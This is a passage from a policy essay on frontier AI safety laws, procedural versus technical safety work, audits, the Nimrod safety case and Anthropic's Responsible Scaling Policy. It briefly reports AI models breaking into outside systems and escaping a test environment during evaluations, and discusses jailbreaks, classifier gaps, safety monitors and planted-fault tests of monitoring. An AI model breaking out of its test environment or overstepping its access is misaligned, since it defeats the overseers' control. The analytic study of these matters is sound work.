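Critics can reply that capture may come later. All three laws require developers to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate industry-consensus best practices. The leading companies will probably write many of those practices, and they may favor tests that need equipment they already own. A legislature could then lower the revenue threshold, or big customers could demand the same practices from all developers. Illinois also requires auditors to have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Few firms are likely to qualify at first, and the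 largest developers may have already booked them by the time another company needs its first audit.

These possibilities are good reasons to watch how the standards develop, but the laws don't have these effects now. It would be a stronger sign of capture if a large developer lobbied to extend its own duties to much smaller companies while opposing anything that added to its own costs. But even proof of a selfish motive wouldn't show that a rule is useless, because a company can profit from a rule that also reduces risk.

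### Companies near the line

A threshold spares companies below it the cost of compliance, but those that cross it face that cost all at once. Suppose the full duties cost $8 million a year, and a developer just below the threshold, with revenue of $499 million, keeps 20 percent of any additional revenue as profit. It would need another $40 million in sales to pay for the duties. Until its revenue reached about $540 million, it would be better off staying below the threshold.

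Firms respond to regulatory thresholds. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found that unusually many French firms stopped growing just short of 50 employees, the point at which several labor regulations begin to apply. AI developers have less reason to stop, since a company that doubles its revenue every year gets from $500 million to $540 million in about six weeks. A slower-growing company might hold back, but it couldn't avoid the threshold by splitting in two, because the laws count affiliated companies' revenue together.

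A developer could also avoid the rule by staying below 10^26 operations. That might reduce risk if it made the model less capable, but a developer that found a more efficient training method could build an equally dangerous model below the threshold and have no obligations under the rule. New York and Illinois count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by dividing its training into stages.

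The revenue threshold has the opposite weakness: it exempts some companies that could afford the duties. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and nothing to sell yet doesn't count as a large frontier developer, however capable its models are. The findings in *California SB 53* (2025) call for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but revenue is a better measure of what a company can afford than of the danger its models pose.

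One alternative is to base the threshold on a company's spending on AI development. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for rules of this kind in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). An entity-based threshold depends on the company as a whole and not on any single model. The state laws already use one in part, because a developer owes the full duties only if it has both a large enough model and enough revenue. A spending threshold would cover the laboratory with $5 billion, and it wouldn't go out of date whenever someone found a cheaper way to train a model.

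However, a spending threshold could lead companies to cut safety research. If the threshold were $1 billion and a company planned to spend $1.02 billion, the cheapest way to avoid the duties might be to cut $20 million of safety research. Leaving safety research out of the total would solve that problem, but it would encourage companies to relabel other work as safety research, as a required minimum share for safety would.

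It would be simpler to phase the duties in. A developer might owe a framework at $300 million in revenue, regular risk summaries at $500 million and an audit at $1 billion. Each step would then cost less, so fewer companies would have a reason to stop below it. Illinois has a small version of this, giving a company 90 days after it first qualifies as large before the audit duty begins. (Researchers could compare companies on either side of a line to measure what a duty does, but at present there are very few to compare.)

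### Whether more developers would make AI safer

Even if a rule keeps new companies out, people disagree about whether that makes AI more dangerous. One worry is that each new competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. Suppose a developer wants two more months to test a model, and each of its rivals has a 30 percent chance of releasing a similar one in that time. If those chances are independent, going from one rival to three raises the chance that somebody else releases first from 30 percent to about 66 percent, which makes the extra testing a much bigger commercial risk.

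Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) built a more general model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, the team that finishes ahead builds the first advanced AI, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful that team was. They found that adding teams can increase the danger, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. If skill matters more, the leading team can be careful without losing its lead, and a newcomer far behind it changes little.

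In the same model, the danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's progress, because a company that learns it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners. Required reports could therefore make a race worse if they revealed how close each developer was to its next advance. The state laws reduce this risk by letting developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. Reading about a competitor's safeguards might also reassure a developer that it doesn't have to cut corners to keep up.

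New companies can also make AI safer. They may try methods that established developers have neglected, give safety researchers somewhere else to work, and let customers leave a careless supplier. Power over the technology would also be less concentrated if more companies could build it.

Anthropic's history supports both sides of this debate. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 with an emphasis on safety, and it has since developed safeguards such as classifiers that block dangerous content. It has also become one of OpenAI's strongest competitors, which pressures both companies to release models sooner. It is hard to tell whether a rule that prevented its founding would have reduced risk, partly because nobody can observe what its founders would have achieved had they stayed at OpenAI.

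The harm of excluding startups is clearer when they don't train frontier models. A company that sells tools for testing AI agents adds little to the race between developers and may help all of them find faults. If a rule priced it out, its safety work would be lost and the race would continue at almost the same speed. The 10^26 threshold avoids most of that loss by exempting such companies. Those still at risk of exclusion are mainly companies that want to train their own frontier models. Their entry could speed up the race, but they would also have the models that safety researchers most need to study.

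## When visible procedure replaces technical safety work

A large developer can afford to meet every duty in the state laws and still become less safe if procedures replace harder technical work. Procedural substitution is a shift of effort or confidence from technical safety work to procedures that are easier to show. The term covers lost time, changed rewards and false confidence, which have different remedies.

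Lost time is the simplest. A researcher who spends a week writing a risk report can't spend that week testing the model.

A safety researcher's incentives can change even if no rule takes up her time. Suppose her manager starts basing promotions on completed risk assessments because they are easy to count. She may then write more of them and give up a difficult experiment that might have shown nothing.

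Paperwork can create false confidence even if it takes no staff time. Suppose an AI agent writes the risk report overnight, and executives who read it cancel a month of testing that would have found a serious fault. The release is then more dangerous than it would have been without the report.

The only time lost is the researcher's week. The company could make up for it by hiring someone, but the new employee would face the same promotion system, and the executives would still trust the report.

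### How rewards move effort

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed mathematically how rewarding useful work can backfire. An employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one of them. The worker has limited attention, so giving more to one task makes it harder to attend to the other. If the employer pays more for the measured task, the worker shifts effort away from the unmeasured one. Their example is a school that pays teachers according to test scores. Critics expect these teachers to spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity and creative thinking.

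If the employer can't measure the second task at all, the best reward for the first depends on

*B*₁ − *s* × *B*₂.

Here *B*₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, *B*₂ is the same for the unmeasured task, and *s* is the unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. Suppose another hour of procedure adds 2 units of safety and another hour of research adds 5. If each hour of procedure displaces 12 minutes of research (*s* = 0.2), rewarding procedure gains 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit. If it displaces half an hour, the company loses half a unit and shouldn't reward procedure at all. This is the earlier comparison between *r* and *d*, applied to a single hour.

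The result is stronger when the unmeasured task is essential. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how carefully he works, and the job is worthless without some care. In their model, even a small bonus for punctuality leads the builder to put all his effort into speed, so the best contract pays a fixed wage. They assume that he will do some work without a bonus and will divide his time as the homeowner asks. This is probably true of many safety researchers, since they care about the problem they work on.

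Fast-food chains behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Franchisees, who owned their restaurants, kept at least 90 percent of sales after paying royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no pay linked to sales or profit. A manager with a large sales bonus might neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure. But the pattern doesn't show that managers would have done so.

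Regulators use minimum requirements and fines where employers would use bonuses, but both can affect effort in similar ways. If a company risks a $1 million fine for a missing report and no penalty for neglecting an experiment, its managers have a reason to prioritize the report.

The problem shrinks as the neglected task becomes easier to measure, because the employer can then reward both tasks. Another remedy is to divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. A developer could give its compliance staff deadlines and targets, and pay its researchers a salary with no quota of reports.

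### An example with 100 hours

Suppose a safety team has 100 hours to divide between *p* hours of procedure and *t* hours of technical work, and that

safety = 2√*p* + 6√*t*.

The units are arbitrary. The square roots represent diminishing returns, so a team that spends four times as long on a task gets only twice as much safety from it.

| | Procedure | Technical work | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
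| Best split | 10 hours | 90 hours | 63.2 |
| A rule requires 40 hours of procedure | 40 hours | 60 hours | 59.1 |
| Same rule, and the team hires 30 extra hours | 40 hours | 90 hours | 69.6 |

At the best split, one more hour of either task would add about 0.32 units of safety. The rule pushes the team well past that point. The extra 30 hours of procedure add 6.3 units, but the lost technical work would have added 10.4, so the team ends up 4.1 units worse off. Every hour of the procedure does some good, so it isn't safety clutter, but the rule requires too much of it.

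If the team hires people to add 30 hours, it keeps all its technical work and gains the full 6.3 units. Adding 11 or 12 hours would be enough to cancel the loss.

The effect of a rule also depends on how much procedure a team already does. A team that did none would score 60. Requiring 10 hours would raise its score to 63.2, and any requirement of less than 36 hours would keep it above 60. The same 30-hour rule could therefore help a careless developer and harm one that had already found the best split.

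Procedure can also make technical work more productive, an effect the example has so far left out. Researchers can use a good incident log to see which faults keep returning, and a record of failed experiments to avoid repeating them. If the extra 30 hours of procedure made each team member's technical work about 9 percent more productive, the rule would not reduce safety even without hiring. If the gain were 20 percent, safety would rise to 68.4.

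Holmstrom and Milgrom's result also reverses when doing the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier. Then *s* is negative, and rewarding reports brings more research as well. This requires reports to make research easier to do, not just more valuable to the company. Suppose a researcher's experiments are more useful to colleagues when she writes a long summary of each one, but each summary takes a day she would have spent on the next experiment. A bonus for summaries still leads to fewer experiments.

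### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed and touched a hot duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The Nimrod's safety case was meant to find such dangers. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases and a team at the Ministry of Defence did the third, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to figures from the review given in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of deviance*.

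Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's executive summary, which reports that BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot duct was both. At the handover meetings, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards remained. QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team later rated the fire hazard "tolerable". Many of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

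The crews and engineers who knew the Nimrod best had no part in preparing its safety case. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that very few people at the aircraft's home base knew the safety case existed.

This is strong evidence of false confidence, but much weaker evidence of lost time. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* says that the safety case diverted resources from managing safety. However, £400,000 over four years is a small sum for a fleet of military aircraft. The larger loss was that the ministry paid for a search for hazards but mostly received a document.

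It is also hard to say how much worse the safety case was than having none. The design flaws dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989, so they would have existed without it. The document made the aircraft more dangerous only if it stopped somebody from looking for the flaws. In November 2004 the same kind of duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which, according to the review, should have been a "wake up call". People might have taken the rupture more seriously if they hadn't thought experts had just examined the whole aircraft. But the ministry was also reorganizing and trying to cut costs by 20 percent in five years, which could have distracted people just as much.

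Haddon-Cave found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the loss. He did not conclude that the ministry should have dropped the requirement. By his account, the procedure's benefits could have far outweighed the effort it took, but the people responsible for it did it badly. This evidence comes from one accident, and public inquiries don't examine the cases where a safety case prevented a crash.

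His broader criticisms of military safety cases are useful for AI developers, some of which have begun to write safety cases for their models. He found documents padded to justify consultants' invoices, and documents that gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Authors set out to show that a system was safe when they should have looked for ways it wasn't. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process and paid little attention to the argument. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, years before the Nimrod review.

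Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", shorten them and write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly.

His advice limits how far a developer can follow Holmstrom and Milgrom in giving procedural work to separate staff. Compliance officers can file forms and track deadlines. If they also write the risk analysis, the researchers save time, but the analysis may omit what only the researchers know. A developer that outsources its safety case to save researchers' time could end up with the same problem as the Nimrod. The researchers' time is probably worth spending on the parts that depend on knowing the model, such as deciding which failures to look for and judging whether the tests could have found them.

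### What auditors ask companies to correct

Outside auditors may also concentrate on paperwork and miss procedures that do little for safety. *Audit Masquerade* (2024), by Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae, examined 327 corrective actions from safety audits to see what kinds of problem they addressed. According to its subtitle, audits provide "comfort rather than treatment" for serious safety problems.

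On the podcast The Safety of Work, Hutchinson discussed the weak connection between the audits and improvements in physical safety. He thought some audits were badly suited to exploring daily work and its risks. An audit can also "fail silently", because if the auditor misses a hazard, the report looks the same as if there were none. Asked whether audits make work safer, he answered, "Possibly, but it depends."

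The study's method is sensible because a list of corrections shows what an audit led people to work on. We can't tell from such a list whether accidents became less common. Some paperwork corrections, such as replacing a wrong emergency number, may also matter a great deal.

A smaller test gives a sense of the proportions. In *Preventing fatal accidents in construction through the management of barriers*, a client audited 12 activities on two construction projects, using checklists of safeguards against fatal accidents. Of the 144 applicable items, 44 fell short, and 40 of those 44 were cases of inadequate documentation. The researchers say this reflects the checklists, which relied on documents wherever observation and interviews weren't enough to judge a safeguard. Auditors who look mainly at documents will mainly find faults in documents. (A missing inspection record might still mean that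 nobody did the inspection.)

Accident reports also describe what audits miss. In a companion study, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) searched 44 major accident reports for statements about what an audit could have done differently and identified nine kinds of failure. Allford notes in *The process safety audit* that investigators also criticized auditing after the 2005 disasters at Texas City and Buncefield. Accident investigators already know where the danger lay, which makes a missed warning look more obvious than it was. Their reports also can't show how many accidents audits prevented.

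Some practitioners think critics expect the wrong thing from audits. When Peter Bateman asked readers of the New Zealand magazine *Safeguard* about Hutchinson's findings, several replied that an audit samples a company's work against a standard and isn't meant to detect faint signs of disaster. One, Aaron Marshall, said the people who know the work best should look for such signs. Another, Craig Carlyle, said older box-ticking audits had given companies a false sense of security.

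An audit that isn't designed to find hidden dangers may still do its own job well, but passing it is little evidence that a model has none. Customers who hear that a developer passed one of Illinois's audits may mistakenly take that to mean its models are safe.

### Rules without a minimum standard

Companies have the most room for empty procedure when a law is vague about what they must achieve. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied this in American employment law, where civil rights laws banned discrimination but left it unclear what employers had to do to comply. Many employers set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Edelman called these symbolic structures because they showed attention to the law whether or not they changed who got hired or promoted. She also found that judges increasingly accepted them as evidence of compliance, often without examining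 how well they worked. Setting up such structures doesn't require bad faith. The people in the new offices may believe in their work, and some of the offices do reduce discrimination.

California's SB 53 similarly lets each large developer decide how demanding its own safety framework is. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that a company could in effect write that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. Even if a company found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use, the law would not require it to reduce that risk. ARI preferred the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed, which required developers to have reasonable safeguards and avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks.

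Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* reaches a similar conclusion. It rates the law against ten principles and finds two absent, five vaguely covered and three partly covered. Its main criticism is that the law requires companies to disclose their intentions, whereas catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance.

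Those ratings are weaker evidence than they look. The analysis gives the law a lower score partly because it doesn't require audits or research into models' internal workings. Many of the missing requirements are themselves unproven, so a law with a higher score wouldn't necessarily make AI safer. The complaint about verification is stronger, because an unverified promise can create confidence regardless of the other rules.

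Defenders of the law reply that publication partly substitutes for a standard. A company that plans to do almost nothing has to say so where customers, journalists and its own employees can read it. ARI itself accepts that the law lets the public and independent experts criticize what companies do. Outsiders can compare two frameworks and ask why one developer tests for a danger that the other ignores. They can also dispute a developer's conclusions, as METR has done in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Legislators can compare published frameworks before they write one approach into law.

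This reply is convincing only when outsiders can check the developer's claims. A critic can check little in a statement that a developer "monitors agents continuously", but much more in a statement that its monitor caught 83 of 100 deliberately planted faults. Developers may also redact parts of what they publish, and the specialists best able to judge the rest are scarce and in demand elsewhere.

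Publication can also strengthen the incentives that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. Suppose a newspaper ranks developers by how many of 20 recommended topics their frameworks cover. Each company then has a reason to add a paragraph on every missing topic but none to improve a test that readers can't see. A ranking based on how many planted faults each developer caught would reward technical work, provided that someone independent planted the faults and kept them secret. Outside criticism therefore helps most when critics judge results, or at least the quality of the evidence, and least when they count documents.

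A legislature setting a minimum standard could require a 60-page risk assessment, or it could require evidence that a safeguard works at a stated level. Requiring the assessment would be easy to enforce, but developers could easily comply through paperwork alone. Requiring evidence would direct effort toward the safeguard itself, but nobody yet knows how to write the test for many of the worst dangers. Until someone does, a weak rule that forces disclosure may do less harm than a strong rule that focuses developers on the wrong procedure.

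### Telling substitution from support

The best way to judge a safety report is by whether it has ever changed a decision to release a model. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that its safety reviews have some influence on releases. If a developer releases every model on the planned date with the planned safeguards, its reviews may be having no effect.

It can take years to tell whether a review that keeps approving releases is working. If a working review would change one release in five, ten approvals in a row would still happen by chance about 11 percent of the time, and a developer with three major releases a year would need more than three years to accumulate ten. The review might also work by making engineers fix problems before they submit a release. An investigator could check for this by comparing early test results with those for the version the reviewers saw,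 and by asking the engineers why they made each change.

An auditor could more quickly examine the list of corrections, sorting the last 50 by whether they changed a model, a safeguard, a test or only a document. If 45 changed only documents, either the technical work was already excellent or nobody was examining it. Planting a few technical faults before the next review would help show which explanation is right.

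The people who signed off on the Nimrod safety case could have asked how many hazards were still open. A developer's board can ask the same question before a release, along with who accepted each remaining risk and on what evidence. It can also ask a few researchers who work with the model whether they recognize the report's description of it. If they have never seen the report, its authors probably missed something.

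An investigator would look at people's careers to detect a shift in rewards. Suppose two researchers come up for promotion, one with twelve completed assessments and the other with one experiment that exposed a flaw in the company's monitoring. If the first kind of researcher is nearly always the one promoted, others will notice and choose their work accordingly. Difficult experiments could then disappear even if the number of hours officially reserved for research stayed the same.

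False confidence can also be measured by asking executives, before and after they read a report, how often they expect the monitoring system to miss a dangerous action. Suppose their average answer falls from 20 percent to 5 percent. If a test with 100 planted actions then shows that the system misses 20, the report has made their estimates less accurate, and they may release a model they would otherwise have held back.

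## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a test of the argument

Anthropic published a demanding safety framework in September 2023, worked under it for nearly two and a half years, and then dropped some of its most ambitious requirements. In February 2026 Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published an account of which requirements had helped and which had hindered. The case is useful because people inside frontier developers rarely describe in public what a safety requirement displaced.

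### Thresholds and safety levels

Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the general idea behind Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic was the first company to adopt it. The policy consisted mainly of if-then commitments, such as a promise of stronger safeguards once a model could help someone make a biological weapon. In its announcement of the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) explains that it grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2 and applied to more capable models. The company left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them.

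The policy implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that a footnote had always contained an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an "extreme emergency". The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

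Karnofsky says he never saw a voluntary pause as a core goal. He wanted companies to hurry to meet standards they would be embarrassed to miss, and to try out practices that governments could later require. He also hoped the thresholds would build agreement about which capabilities were dangerous.

One early requirement was a three-month deadline for model tests. In October 2024, Anthropic reported its own lapses in its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late because its teams used the extra time to get better at drawing out what the models could do. The next version allowed six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush. Like the four-hour antibiotic rule, the deadline had put pressure on the judgment it was meant to secure. Anthropic changed its rule after 13 months, much sooner than hospitals got rid of theirs.

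The same review found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as giving a model several attempts and keeping the best one, and more time doesn't help unless it is used to test properly.

### What the third level achieved

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for its most capable models in May 2025. It could no longer make a good case that their risk was low, though it hadn't shown that they were dangerous. ASL-3 had a deployment standard, meant mainly to keep people with modest resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons, and a security standard, meant to prevent theft of a model's weights.

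Karnofsky's clearest success story is the deployment standard. He believes that Anthropic's models now resist jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) on these subjects far better than they would have without something very like the policy. The policy created pressure to stop jailbreaks, which is largely why researchers prioritized new work on the Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic later sharply reduced the computing power the classifiers use.

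Once the classifiers existed, engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partner companies offering Anthropic's models ran the same checks. These people had different managers and priorities, but they all knew that Anthropic's leaders supported the goal because the company had published it. An executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer also followed the relevant decisions across the company. Karnofsky thinks that without this, only some teams would have cared about jailbreaks, and the protection would have been weak because so many things had to go right.

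Comparing only hours would miss this benefit. Suppose a safeguard works only if six teams each spend 100 hours on it. If five do so voluntarily and the sixth is too busy, the company has spent 500 hours for nothing. Requiring the sixth team to take part adds 100 hours and makes the first 500 worthwhile.

Even so, Karnofsky is "pretty uncertain" whether stopping these jailbreaks was worth all the effort. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, and after a well-funded randomized trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The classifiers prevented little harm if its models would have given weapon-makers little real help.

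Somewhat stronger evidence has appeared since. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints an October statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that the company had seen concerning results in trials of how much its models help with biology and had blocked potential attempts to misuse them for biological weapons. A blocked attempt suggests that somebody tried, but it doesn't show that they would have succeeded. Amodei was also defending his company's record at the time.

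The classifiers also had a serious lapse. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A public commitment had kept the classifiers a priority across the company but hadn't ensured that anyone checked whether they were working everywhere. How much this weakens Karnofsky's example depends on how many dangerous requests could have got through.

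### A report that changed later decisions

Karnofsky also defends the safeguards report that Anthropic wrote when it activated ASL-3, which explained to its board and the public why the company believed it met the deployment standard. He worked on the report and found the exercise helpful. The writers had to collect information from all over the company, which showed them where the protections were weakest and which parts of the argument the rest depended on.

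The report kept affecting decisions after it was finished. When staff discussed exempting a customer from the classifiers or changing how they worked, someone would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. This discouraged changes that increased risk but still let the company make them when it had a good reason.

That is a much better result than the Nimrod safety case produced. But Karnofsky helped write the safeguards report, and people tend to think well of documents they have worked hard on. A requirement to explain deliberate changes also wouldn't expose a gap nobody knew about.

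### Weight protection and everyday security

Karnofsky calls the policy's effect on security mixed. The policy led Anthropic to build up its security capacity faster, which he thinks was good. But much of the effort went into a few measures, especially egress bandwidth controls, which limit how quickly data can leave the company's systems. A large model's weights take up a lot of space, so under these limits a thief would need longer to copy them and would be more likely to be caught. He considers the controls a reasonable bet, though open to debate.

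He worries that this focus led Anthropic to underinvest in what he calls the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against many kinds of attack. A manager with ten security engineers could cite a published commitment as a reason to assign them to preventing weight theft, but had no similar reason to assign them to routine fixes. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this neglect when an employer rewards only one of two useful tasks.

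This is the most direct example of opportunity cost in Karnofsky's account, because the work he suggests Anthropic neglected was also safety work. But he says only that this may have happened, and does not say how many engineers moved or what they would have done instead.

Later events don't show that the policy did damage by drawing engineers away from everyday security. In 2026, Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests after a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. That looks like a failure of everyday security, but nothing shows that the engineers who built the egress controls would otherwise have checked those test environments. OpenAI's models also broke out of a test in July, under a different framework.

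People at Anthropic also disagreed about what the security standard required. Some thought it required preventing even a skilled employee with authorized access to the weights from stealing them, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. In May 2025, the month Anthropic activated ASL-3, it amended a footnote so that the standard excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as insiders working for a state. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state.

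Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would probably meet the lower standard even without the egress controls. If so, much of the effort that may have displaced everyday security wasn't strictly necessary for compliance, and the requirement's opportunity cost can't be estimated until people agree on what it requires.

### Levels that nobody could reach

Staff generally understood the higher safety levels to mean protecting model weights against state-backed attackers, and perhaps making models resist jailbreaks by those attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting it so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND that calls the highest security standard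 "currently not possible".

The urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3 disappeared. According to Karnofsky, the company could either gamble on projects that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope that it wouldn't have to meet the standards soon. So an impossible requirement may take up less staff time than a difficult one, because people stop trying to meet it.

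It can still distort their judgment. If Anthropic had declared that a model had passed one of these thresholds, its policy would have required a pause or slowdown. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

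The evidence was ambiguous enough for such pressure to matter. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Better studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

A similar problem arose two weeks before the rewrite. Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, which was the policy's next threshold for AI research ability. But it admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like, so it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

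These higher levels took up almost no staff time, but they created a risk that someone would misjudge a dangerous model because the consequences of an honest answer were too burdensome. Karnofsky's account therefore supports the worry about distorted incentives more strongly than it supports the simpler claim that compliance uses up researchers' hours.

Anthropic could have tried to relieve the pressure by letting outsiders decide when a model had passed a threshold. That might have made the assessment more honest, but it wouldn't have addressed Karnofsky's other objection, that pausing alone would often be a mistake even if the assessment was right. Some rivals aren't far behind and would see a pause as an opportunity, and while the evidence remained ambiguous, much of the world would think Anthropic was raising a false alarm.

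### Ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial

Karnofsky concludes that a good public goal should be ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial, meaning that achieving it should still look like a good use of effort if circumstances change. Some of his examples meet this test better than others.

| Goal | Ambitious? | Achievable? | Robustly beneficial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes, as it turned out | Uncertain |
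| Protect weights even from skilled insiders | Yes | Not in the time available | Uncertain |
| Protect weights, but not from skilled insiders | Not very | Yes | Uncertain |
| Meet the higher levels, pausing if necessary | Yes | No | Not for one company acting alone |

The third condition is close to a test of opportunity cost. While drafting its new goals, Anthropic asked when it might regret a commitment because other work would reduce risk more. Even the jailbreak goal, Karnofsky's best example, doesn't clearly pass, because making models very hard to jailbreak on a few subjects could be worth less than making them fairly hard to jailbreak on many.

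Basing safety goals on what is achievable causes problems because the company usually knows best what it can achieve and has a reason to aim low. An achievable goal may also be too weak to prevent the worst outcomes. Suppose a well-resourced state can steal a model's weights unless the company's security reaches 80 on a scale of 100. Raising security from 30 to 50 would stop some criminals but not the state. Someone who thinks most of the danger comes from the state would consider this improvement nearly worthless, while someone worried about many kinds of attacker would welcome it.

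Karnofsky takes the second kind of view about AI risk in general. He wants as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain", and he rejects the idea that disaster is nearly certain unless safety measures improve dramatically. Part of the disagreement over the rewrite is about whether small improvements add up. If they do, it makes sense to replace impossible standards with achievable ones, but if only a very high standard would work, an achievable goal could distract people from the need to slow down.

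### The February 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on February 24, 2026. It separated what Anthropic would do regardless of what its rivals did from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections as its own commitment. The policy made stronger measures, such as securing model weights against states, recommendations for the industry, and it dropped the implied promise to pause.

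Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is a public list of nonbinding goals, and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes what the models can do and how the safeguards work, and assesses the overall risk. It also covers models used only inside the company if they could pose significant extra risk. The policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances, although Anthropic began trying it before the policy required it.

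Anthropic then amended the policy three times by the end of May. The first amendment clarified that the threshold for AI-accelerated research meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. It also clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause. The second let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help govern the company, request external reviews and approve the reviewers. The third revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

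Within six weeks of the rewrite, Anthropic had achieved two of its Roadmap goals by launching a set of "moonshot" security research projects and writing an internal report on how different data-retention rules could improve its safeguards. Both goals measured activity, and a company can launch a research project that discovers nothing. Anthropic then replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects. Some other goals were harder to satisfy with activity alone. One was to develop a way of attacking its own systems, probably heavily automated, that would outperform the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find flaws.

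Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also have committed to minimum staffing or investment for the Roadmap. That would have made the Roadmap's goals harder to neglect when the company was busy.

### The charge of a broken promise

Many of the policy's critics cared less about the new goals than about the promise Anthropic had dropped. Oliver Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus, so that it couldn't give in to temptation later. He argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. Another commenter said people had relied on the promise when making career decisions.

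Karnofsky replied that his writing had always discussed escape clauses, and that he had expected these policies to work mainly by influencing regulation. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but said he had seen few specifics about who promised what and who relied on it. One commenter responded by citing Karnofsky's earlier definition of if-then commitments, under which a company would delay development "if needed" to get its safeguards ready.

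The rewrite damaged trust, which may also hurt other companies. A voluntary promise is useful partly because governments, employees and rivals can plan around it. If they now expect developers to abandon any promise that becomes burdensome, they will give less credit to the next company that makes a sincere one. Williams and Freund also worry that other developers will weaken their commitments without adding anything like the risk reports.

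But Williams and Freund became more favorable to the rewrite as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options if it couldn't meet its standards. It could pause and fall behind, use its escape clause and play down the risk it was adding, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Several people who accused the company of breaking its word also thought it was better to announce the change in advance than to break the promise quietly later.

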